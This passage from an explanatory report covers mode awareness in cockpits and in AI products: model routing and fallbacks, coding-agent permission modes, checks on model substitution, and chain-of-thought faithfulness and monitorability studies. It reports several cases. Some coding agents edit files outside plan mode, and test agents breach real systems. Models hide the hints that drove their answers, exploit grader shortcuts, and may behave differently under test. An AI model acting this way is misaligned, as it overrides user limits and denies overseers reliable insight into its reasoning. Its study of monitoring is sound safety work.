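Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, rank displays by how assertive they are. The least assertive only show information. More assertive ones highlight something or make a recommendation, and others interrupt until the user acknowledges a message. At the most assertive level, the technology stops the user's work or takes control. Jalaeian and colleagues advise designers to use assertive signals sparingly, because a forceful but misleading interruption can seriously harm performance.

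Pilots may also object to a signal from the start, even if it is easy to notice. The professional pilots in the green border experiment strongly opposed announcing mode changes by sound, though their objection doesn't prove that sound would fail.

Short experiments don't measure these drawbacks well, because people may take weeks to start ignoring an alert. Most of the research that Dönmez Özkan and colleagues reviewed took place in simulators or laboratories, and they found only one long-term study of ordinary use, the six-month Tesla study described earlier. They conclude that existing mode displays are often simple and sometimes outdated, but hard to add to without overloading the user. They consider predictive displays promising because these could reduce the need for separate mode indicators.

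### Why successful redesigns stayed out of the cockpit

According to Mumaw, a handful of redesigns have removed or reduced pilots' confusion and errors, yet the interfaces of the newest airliners have changed little, which he blames on economics. He and Daniel Boorman designed a new interface for the autopilot and flight management system, which they and L. R. Prada evaluated experimentally in 2006.

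Airlines want pilots to be able to fly different versions of an aircraft under a common type rating, the qualification to fly a particular type. If a new version has a very different interface, regulators may require more training or a separate rating. Training takes pilots off revenue flights and uses expensive simulators. Regulators may also demand changes to an unfamiliar design late in development. A manufacturer that keeps the old interface avoids most of these costs, while the consequences of continued mode confusion are spread over many airlines and years.

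In 2020, a US House committee reported that Boeing had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per 737 MAX if pilots needed simulator training to fly it. The agreement did not concern mode displays, but it gave Boeing a strong reason to avoid changes that pilots would have to learn.

Mumaw worked at Boeing and knows the industry well, but he also designs alternative displays and has an interest in seeing them adopted. His explanation is plausible, but economics may not be the only obstacle. In the green border experiment, people without flight training adapted to the new display much better than pilots did. Experienced pilots may therefore make more mistakes during a transition, which could give a manufacturer a safety reason to keep a familiar layout. A regulator could also reasonably find the evidence for new displays insufficient, since much of it comes from small simulator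 studies or pilots' opinions.

Regulators and manufacturers can also cite some progress. Nicholas Sabatini, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, told Lacagnina (2006) that there had been "significant improvements" since the agency's 1996 review, but that more were needed as new kinds of navigation came into use. Boeing had a programme on mode awareness by 2000, and Mumaw (2000) presented its ideas for improving training, monitoring, the interface and the automation itself. Airbus gave the two descent targets different display formats after the Strasbourg crash. A side view of the flight path became available on the Boeing 737 in 2003, and Etherington and colleagues list it as an option on the Boeing 777 and 787 and the Airbus A350.

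These changes weaken the claim that little has changed, but they don't refute it. The side view shows the planned path and the aircraft's current direction but not upcoming mode changes, and because it is optional, it helps only where airlines buy it. Mumaw's interpreter display is meant to avoid the same obstacles. Because it keeps the old controls and labels, it should require less retraining than a complete redesign, though pilots would have one more display to check.

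### What the rules require

The American rule on flight guidance systems, updated in 2006, requires manufacturers to show active and armed modes. They must also design the controls, indications and alerts to minimise errors and confusion about how the system behaves. They must group the controls and indications logically and make the indications visible to each pilot. If the autopilot disconnects, a sound and a visual signal must warn the crew.

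A broader rule from 2013, section 25.1302, requires equipment the crew uses to behave predictably and unambiguously where its behavior matters to operating the aircraft. The crew must also be able to see the effects of their actions where safety depends on it. These rules cover understanding as well as visibility, but they allow manufacturers to keep text labels. An aircraft developed from an older type can follow older rules in some areas, which limits how quickly a new standard reaches the fleet.

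*Best Practices for Evaluating Flight Deck Interfaces for Transport Category Aircraft* (Billman, Mumaw and Feary, 2019), published by NASA, gives guidance on judging whether a display minimises confusion. It covers how to evaluate displays for attention, awareness and understanding.

The closest international equivalent for cars is UN Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024. It covers driver control assistance systems, which roughly correspond to Level 2. The car must show whether the system is on standby or active. It must also monitor whether the driver is engaged in driving and give increasingly strong warnings if not. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan apply UN vehicle regulations, but the United States does not.

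The distinction between standby and active is important but may not be enough. A driver shown only these two modes could not tell "armed" from "cancelled", which require different buttons in a conventional cruise control.

Jalaeian and colleagues published a mode-clarity heuristic in December 2025 under which designers should keep the current mode permanently visible and convey how the system works in that mode, what goals it pursues, and what will make it change modes. This covers nearly everything an operator needs for mode awareness. Under a separate heuristic, designers should make the automation's future actions reasonably predictable.

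The researchers derived the full set of fourteen heuristics from 120 articles and revised it after two groups of practitioners, eight people and then thirteen, had used it to assess technologies. The second group rated how clearly each technology followed each heuristic. This tested whether practitioners could apply the heuristics, but Jalaeian and colleagues say they still need empirical evaluation in practice. An experiment could compare a display that follows the mode-clarity heuristic with one that does not, and count how often users of each are wrong about the mode.

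## How users of AI products judge which model and settings are active

An AI product's settings determine which language model answers, how long it reasons first, which tools it can use, and whether it may act without asking. Engineers defined these modes, so a product could display them exactly, but users often see only a menu, an occasional notice and the answer. The makers' help pages and release notes are the best record of what users were shown, though they rarely show how often users misjudged the mode.

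### Automatic routing in ChatGPT

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in its chat service ChatGPT in August 2025, the name covered more than one model. OpenAI described a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router's choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the request needed tools, and explicit wishes such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of the models answered instead. Users therefore couldn't tell from the menu entry "GPT-5" which model had answered.

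OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router, or "autoswitcher", was out of commission for part of GPT-5's first day, making the model seem "way dumber" (Axios, *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*, 2025). In the same statement, he promised to make it clearer which model was answering (Willison, 2025).

If Altman was right, users who complained about poor answers had judged the answers correctly but could easily have misidentified the cause. A weak model, a broken router and a working router that classified a hard question as easy could all produce a poor answer under the same label. Altman also said OpenAI was adjusting how the router made its decisions, so some poor answers may have come from a router that was working as designed. Only OpenAI has the records that could distinguish these causes.

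OpenAI soon let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking". The Decoder reported that users could also hover over the "Regenerate" button to see which model had written an answer. The menu did not show this information, but users could see it on the button only after the answer and only if they checked. Someone who doesn't suspect a switch has little reason to check.

OpenAI introduced a more contentious kind of routing in September 2025. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said that reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. The switch applied to single messages, and The Decoder reported that ChatGPT did not notify users, who could find out only by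 asking it. One user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* called the model menu "basically UI theater".

That complaint resembles the FAA's objection to using a switch position to show an autopilot's mode. The menu showed the model the user had requested, but ChatGPT could use a different one. OpenAI may have been right that the other model gave better answers in a crisis. A prominent notice might have upset someone already in distress, but a small label under the answer would have avoided most of that risk.

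In October 2025 OpenAI switched sensitive messages from its reasoning model to its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, for users who had chosen "Auto" or a model without reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an updated version of GPT-5 Instant performed as well on these messages as the reasoning model. OpenAI still promised only that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

### When the label stays the same and the setting changes

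Users can also be wrong about a setting they chose themselves. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the "Standard" and "Light" thinking times for GPT-5.2 because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The change also shortened "Extended" by mistake, so until OpenAI restored it on 4 February, people who had selected "Extended" got less reasoning than before under the same label. They might have noticed faster answers, but these were weak evidence that the setting had changed, because thinking time also varies with the question.

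Other changes were deliberate. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically switching users of the free and cheapest paid plans to a reasoning model. After the change, a free user who had learned in November that hard questions went to a stronger model was mistaken.

Many people would take visible reasoning as a sign that a reasoning model is at work. This sign was only partly reliable with GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, users who selected "Thinking" manually always saw a trace of the reasoning, but when ChatGPT switched to "Thinking" automatically, it might not show one if the reasoning was brief. Users who saw a trace could therefore conclude that the model had reasoned, but they couldn't tell either way without one. The larger limits that OpenAI listed for how much text the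 model could take in at once also applied only when users selected "Thinking" manually.

ChatGPT's current menu offers levels of thinking instead of a choice between a fast model and a reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that GPT-6 Sol powers every level from "Instant" to "Extra High", while "Pro" uses GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-6 menu entry does not show the name "Sol". On the $200 plan, ChatGPT automatically switches users who reach their weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 at the "Medium" level.

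Users who read the documentation may still not know which model is active. The same help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna as the model for free users, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October 2026 list GPT-6 Luna, with the rollout to those users starting the next day. One page may be out of date, but a free user who read only one of them could get the wrong answer.

### What "with fallback" means for Claude

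Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, switches models for a different reason. Its most capable models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so automated classifiers check every request. When a classifier flags one, a less capable model usually answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* list the main cases:

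| Model the user selected | Subject that triggers the fallback | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Biology, chemistry and life sciences with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 or 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Biology with possible harmful uses; some work on developing advanced language models | Opus 5 |

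The classifiers check everything the model reads, including web pages, files and its memory of earlier conversations, so someone who asks for a harmless summary can trigger a fallback through a passage they have never seen. Anthropic makes this indirect mode change visible. The user sees a notice, the answer names the model that wrote it, and the model menu switches to the weaker model for the rest of the conversation. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that the conversation pauses and they decide what to do.

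If the fallback happens early in a long conversation, most of the later answers come from the weaker model, and a user who missed the notice may blame the stronger model for their quality. People can misread test scores in the same way. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, has an entry for "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)". Its score reflects the combined system, since another model may have answered some of the questions.

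Developers who connect their own programs to Claude get a different indication. Unless they set up a fallback, a flagged request produces no substitute answer. Anthropic's developer guide shows that the server returns the code 200, which normally means success on the web, and gives "refusal" as the reason the model stopped. A program that checked only the code would treat a refusal as a completed answer. The code is a proxy indicator because it shows only that the server handled the request, not whether the model did what the developer asked.

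At first, Anthropic did not tell users when it was restricting Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. The model's documentation described the restriction when Fable 5 was released in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable would still respond to such requests, but with its effectiveness deliberately limited in a way that was "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

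That is only three requests in 10,000, but they would mostly come from people who build or study language models. They could not have distinguished a deliberately weakened answer from Fable's best. A researcher testing the model might have published a wrong conclusion about it. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and replaced the hidden restriction with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. Willison welcomed this but wanted the company to drop that category of refusals.

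### Permission modes in coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands on a computer. A wrong belief about its mode can therefore do more damage than a poor answer. The documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, describes six permission modes:

- **Manual**: the agent asks before most edits, commands and network access.
- **Accept edits**: it can change files in the working folder and run some common file commands without asking.
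- **Plan**: it investigates and proposes changes but should not make them.
- **Auto**: a second model reviews actions instead of the user and blocks those it considers dangerous.
- **Don't ask**: it refuses any action that would have required a question.
- **Bypass permissions**: almost everything runs immediately.

In a terminal, a status bar always shows the active mode, and the user presses Shift+Tab to move to the next one. But when Claude has presented a plan and is waiting for a decision, the same keys approve the plan. A user who only wanted to leave plan mode could start the work by accident. Tesler objected to modes in text editors for the same reason.

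Some of the mode names can also mislead users. In Claude Code's configuration files, Manual mode is named "default", although new sessions now normally start in auto mode. A developer who reads "default" in a file could therefore mistake it for the usual starting mode. "Plan mode on" means that Claude has instructions to plan first, but nothing blocks its edits if the user started the session with the option to bypass permissions.

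A user may also think an instruction is still in force after it has disappeared. In Claude Code's auto mode, a user can write "don't push", meaning that the agent should not upload code, and the reviewing model will block uploads. That model finds the instruction by rereading the conversation before each check. In a long session, Claude Code shortens the earlier part of the conversation to save space, and the instruction may be lost. The status bar doesn't show this loss because the mode hasn't changed. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything the user needs to guarantee.

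Reports from users of Cursor, another coding tool with a plan mode, describe the damage such mistakes can do. In *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage*, a user says that Cursor left plan mode by itself and carried out an unfinished plan, deleting and changing files and creating almost 50 new ones. If so, this was mode confusion. The evidence is limited because the user asked Cursor itself to analyse the failure, and a language model's account of why it did something can be wrong.

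Replies on Cursor's forum make the general problem more credible. A reply in *Cursor started plan implementation and editing files without leaving Plan mode* explains that the model took "Do it" as permission to start work when the user wanted the plan changed, and refers to "a known class of bugs with auto-switching between modes". In *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, Mohit confirms that the agent could occasionally edit files in plan mode and advises users to start a new chat, where the restriction works more reliably.

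This advice suggests that the restriction depended at least partly on the model following instructions. The user in that thread was right that plan mode was selected and reasonably expected it to prevent edits. Software that refused every edit in plan mode would have helped, but a clearer label would not have.

Even in Manual mode, the label shows only that the user will be asked for permission, and the user may not read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

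Anthropic ran this comparison to support a change to its own product, and the testers were not working on code they cared about. People protecting their own files would probably be more careful. The company also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, but this is weak evidence by itself, because careful reviewers would approve almost as many if nearly all the commands were safe. The decline during a session is more informative, and it resembles the way pilots learn to ignore nuisance alerts. It suggests that a team relying on "Manual" as proof of human review should check how often anyone refuses a request.

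### Judging an answer by its style

Users who can't see which model wrote a response may guess from its speed, tone, length and apparent effort. Research has mostly examined a related judgement, whether the answer is correct. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which for multiple-choice questions they took from the probabilities it assigned to the options.

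The study measured two gaps between people and models. The calibration gap is the difference between how confident people are in the model's answers and how confident the model is. If a model gives an answer a 60% chance of being right and people who read its fluent explanation give it 85%, the gap is 25 percentage points. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well people and the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. A common measure of this ability is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

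When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated how often the answers were correct, and they were worse than the models at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording to express low, medium or high confidence, and gave either a long explanation, a short one or only the statement of confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate. When the wording matched the model's own confidence, people overestimated accuracy less and came closer to the models at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

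The experiment suggests that a weaker model could pass for a stronger one by writing at length in a confident tone. It did not ask people to identify a model or a setting, so it can't show how often they mistake one for another. Users might also trust answers more just because they know a reasoning model is active, but this would need a separate test. The experiment used old models, though its finding about length concerns readers, who have changed less.

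### Checking whether a service runs the model it names

The simplest check is to ask the model its name, but the answer can be wrong because a language model cannot directly inspect the computer it runs on. It gets the name from its training or from hidden instructions that the product adds to the conversation. Training text from the internet includes many statements by other chatbots, and DeepSeek-V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT after its release in December 2024. A dishonest service could also instruct a cheap model to give the name of an expensive one.

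OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. This promise is more credible if the product gives the model up-to-date information, but the answer is then only as reliable as that information, which the user can't see. A label generated by the software that chose the model, such as the one Claude's users see after a fallback, involves fewer steps where an error could occur.

Researchers can compare a service's output with that of the model it claims to run. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024) with commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and run as a reference. They sent the same requests to each service and to a reference copy, then tested whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Of 31 combinations of service and model version, 11 gave a different pattern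 of answers from the reference. This does not prove fraud, since a provider might have compressed the model or set it up incorrectly.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), by Will Cai and colleagues, examines how well checks can identify the model a provider is serving when the provider wants to avoid detection. Such a provider might secretly compress the model, replace it for only some requests, or serve the real model when a request looks like a test. The study found that checks based on text alone were unreliable against subtle or adaptive substitutions.

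Users can't easily detect when a provider substitutes a cheaper model for only some requests. Suppose the advertised model answers 80% of test questions correctly and the cheaper one 70%. If the provider always used the cheaper model, a test of 1,000 questions would easily reveal the ten-point drop. If it used the cheaper model for one request in five, the expected score would be 78%, and a two-point drop could be due to chance.

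Cai and colleagues got better results from the probabilities that a model assigns to each fragment of text, but many services do not reveal them. They also discuss secure hardware that could certify which program is running. Both ideas depend on the provider's cooperation. Outsiders also cannot compare a service with a reference copy of the model when the company keeps the model to itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models, so users of those models depend on the label.

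### When a setting records only what someone ordered

People who test AI models also depend on settings, and in the summer of 2026 two laboratories disclosed that some of those settings had not worked as intended. In July, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reported that Anthropic had traced the breaches to misconfigured evaluations. In August, OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* described how agents that were supposed to be isolated during a test attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

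An entry such as "isolated" or "simulated" in a test's configuration shows what the engineers requested, and like the lamp at Three Mile Island, it can look the same whether or not the request has taken effect. The engineers could learn more by checking that an attempt to reach an outside computer from within the test fails. They would need to repeat this check during the run, because a capable agent may find a route that was not obvious at the start.

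### What European law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the system safely.

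The article does not mention modes or require a label for the active model. But an overseer who doesn't know that a weaker model has taken over may misinterpret the output or overlook an anomaly, so a developer could struggle to meet these requirements without showing the change. The article applies only to systems that count as high-risk, which excludes most everyday uses of chatbots and coding agents.

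The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.

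## Experiments on whether a model's written reasoning shows what drove its answer

The label on an AI product shows, at best, which model and settings produced an answer. To find out what led the model to that answer, people tend to look at its chain of thought, which reads like an account of how the model worked the answer out. Researchers often read it that way too. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought and found that 244 treated it as a way to interpret the model.

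A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the answer. Researchers test this indirectly, by adding something to the question that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it, because nobody can yet fully interpret a large network's computations.

### The hint experiment step by step

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
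2. Ask the same question with a hint added, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

The third step matters because a hint that had no effect gives the reasoning nothing to report.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 1,000 questions and never picks the option that the hint will later name. With the hints added, it switches to the hinted option 200 times, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 80 of those cases. The raw rate is 40%. But a model's answers vary from run to run, so some of these switches may be chance. To find out how many, the researchers ask the 1,000 questions again without hints, and the model switches to the same options 40 times anyway. The hints therefore account for only about 160 of the 200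 switches, or 80%, and the corrected rate is

*min(0.40 / 0.80, 1) = 50%.*

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a correction of this form. The correction assumes that the reasoning never mentions the hint when the model switched its answer by chance. If the reasoning sometimes does, the corrected rate is too high, so the formula caps it at 1.

Models can often change their answers by chance. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions without hints. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports that the model got 52 questions wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included hints giving the correct answers, those 16 switches would have looked like the model using the hints without saying so. Anthropic's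 researchers later corrected for guessing, but they assumed that a guess was equally likely to land on any option. METR objects that a model may already have ruled some options out.

*CRoS* (2026) takes questions that the model answers correctly without a hint and adds hints that point to wrong answers. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

### The first results

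Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as worked examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards the option the bias favoured, but in their written reasoning the models justified those answers on other grounds. These models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked them to.

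Reasoning models, which came later, write long chains of thought before answering. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a high score. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six types of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. More reinforcement learning raised these rates a little before they levelled off. When the researchers trained models on tasks where a hint gave a shortcut to a high score, the models learned to use the shortcut, but their reasoning mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

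Chen and colleagues also found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. This extra length could mislead readers, because longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

### Twelve newer models and two ways of counting

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the test on 12 models that anyone can download, most of them newer than those Chen and colleagues used. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Five of the hints added text. The sixth only reordered the options, and Young left it out of the main analysis. The added text changed the model's answer to the hinted one in 10,276 cases. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of each model's cases.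 Model size was a poor predictor of this rate.

In one count, Young asked another model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the reasoning depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the other, Young searched the reasoning for telltale words such as "professor", and asked a panel of three models only when the search found nothing. The table gives the results as percentages of the switched answers.

| What the hint told the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search and panel |
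|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| A data tag listed this as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone had got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The professor hint has the highest rate by one count and the second lowest by the other. A model can mention the professor's opinion in its reasoning, then argue for the same option on other grounds without indicating that the opinion made a difference. The word search would count this as faithful, but a judge checking whether the answer depended on the hint might not. The choice of method also affects how the models rank. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B comes first by the word search and panel but seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's judgments.

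The wording of the hints also matters. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. In an earlier test by Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the professor hint 60% of the time and the grader hint 0% of the time. Young wrote the grader hint in plain English instead of computer code, and it had a higher rate than the professor hint by Claude Sonnet 4's count, though not by the word search and panel. METR also found that small changes in how it presented a clue altered the rates.

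So a figure such as 25% or 75% doesn't measure a fixed property of a model. But in all the experiments, every reasoning model tested sometimes switched to a hinted answer without citing the hint as the cause in its reasoning.

### Whether silence about a hint is unfaithful

Some researchers think the hint experiment sets too strict a standard for faithful reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating every unmentioned hint as unfaithful reasoning, because this assumes that a network's computation can be written out cleanly as a series of steps. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers whether a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up through the reasoning, and tests this by having the model rewrite its reasoning from different points. If a hint slightly influences many judgements, its omission can't be traced to any one sentence.

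This is a good reason not to call the reasoning a lie, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to rely on the answer, because the hint changed the answer and nothing in the written reasoning showed this.

Another worry is that planted hints are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary questions instead. One sign is a model giving contradictory answers, such as saying "yes" both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked whether Y is bigger than X, with a different argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and both may be justifications for a "yes" that had some other cause. Reasoning models did better than others on such tests but were still not entirely faithful.

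### When the model needs to write its reasoning down

A model can use the professor's opinion without writing anything, because the hint contains the answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) argued that this changes when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) summarises their finding as showing that the text then becomes a necessary part of the computation, and that a reader can follow it.

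*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, explains why models must write out some kinds of reasoning. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which produce each fragment of text by passing information upwards through a fixed number of layers. Results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only as text that the model writes and then reads. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the last, must therefore pass through the chain of thought. The paper distinguishes this need to write reasoning down from a mere tendency to do so, which further training could more easily remove.

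METR tested the idea by making the clues harder. It gave models math problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. To find out which clues needed written reasoning, METR had the models try to solve each clue on its own and answer immediately.

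METR examined 21,272 runs with clues complex enough to need written reasoning. The reasoning plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue in only three of them. METR deliberately used a generous definition, which would pass reasoning that showed a calculation but attributed it to a dream. By the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, the models were unreliable even when the clue was complex.

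METR also had a second model, which wasn't shown the clue, judge whether the first model had used one. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on clues that the first model could use without written reasoning, perhaps because a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious when little real work precedes it.

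Such a detector is more useful for choosing which runs to check than for establishing which ones used a clue. If the model uses a clue in one run in 1,000, then in 100,000 runs the detector would catch about 99 of the 100 cases and raise about 3,800 false alarms. Only about one flag in 40 would be right. Korbak and colleagues point out that many false alarms may be acceptable if a developer can easily have the model try again.

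In its prompts, METR forcefully told the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often in their reasoning. METR also expects written reasoning to reveal much less about simple behaviours, such as answering to please the user or acting slightly differently in a test than in ordinary use. Acting differently in a test is the behaviour most like a mode, and a model may not need to write any reasoning to do it.

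### From faithfulness to monitorability

A person supervising a model may not need a complete account of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as how well a monitor, usually another model, can predict a property of interest about a model's behaviour. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses long multiplication to show how this differs from faithfulness. Reasoning that omits 2 × 2 = 4 isn't a full record of the computation, but a monitor that can supply the missing fact can still follow it. Monitoring can fail even when the text contains the relevant information, if it is in a form the monitor can't interpret.

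OpenAI uses three kinds of test. In the first, it makes a change, such as adding a hint, and asks the monitor whether the change influenced the model's answer. In the second, the task has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took. In the third, the monitor must predict something that OpenAI can check independently, such as whether a program cheats on its coding task.

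The score is the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of true cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches every true case but clears no innocent ones, so it scores zero.

In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than those that saw only the model's actions and answers. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly and be easier to monitor, but this took more computing. Results varied by subject, and the models' reasoning was very hard to monitor on one test of whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear.

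Chance changes of answer also affect these scores. In one test, Guan and colleagues traced to noise an apparent drop in monitorability during training, which could have been mistaken for the model learning to conceal its reasons. By that stage the hints hardly influenced the model, so most of the apparent effects were due to chance and a monitor had nothing to find. The researchers now run each question 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, use some of the runs to decide whether the hint has a real effect, and compute the score from the rest. Using the same runs for both would favour questions on which chance had exaggerated the effect. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, uses the released tests, also with 30 runs of each kind.

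### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that the new model was harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and was empty or nearly empty more often than Sol's. When OpenAI compared long chains of thought of similar length, the difference mostly disappeared.

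In two tests, Astra's written reasoning still did not show what drove its answers. One test used health questions that came with a patient's opinion, and the other concerned destructive actions. The added information shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, much as Turpin and colleagues had found three years earlier. This is worse for a monitor than an empty chain of thought, because a monitor can see that an empty one contains no information.

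Astra was easier to monitor than Sol from actions and answers alone. In two tests, this was because Astra's answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. OpenAI did not consider some of the other gains meaningful, and a monitor that saw everything still generally did worse with Astra.

OpenAI also measured how well models can control their chain of thought when a user tells them to, for example, write it only in lowercase. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 fragments long, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A few months earlier, the company had published a page titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. This difficulty is good because text that a model can't easily shape is better evidence of what the model is computing. The test measures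 whether models can control their chain of thought on request, not how often they do so unprompted, and obeying an instruction to write in lowercase is not concealment.

In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall, and that it takes the trend in monitorability seriously. OpenAI was measuring its own products, but it had little to gain commercially from announcing a decline in monitorability, so that part of the report is easier to believe.

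The network's design may also matter. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing the next fragment of text. Several safety researchers told Fortune they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the idea further, until models reason without readable text. OpenAI's impression that Astra has less need to write its reasoning down could be explained by this design, or by Astra being a more capable model, which would make the same tasks easier for it.

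### How training can change the indicator

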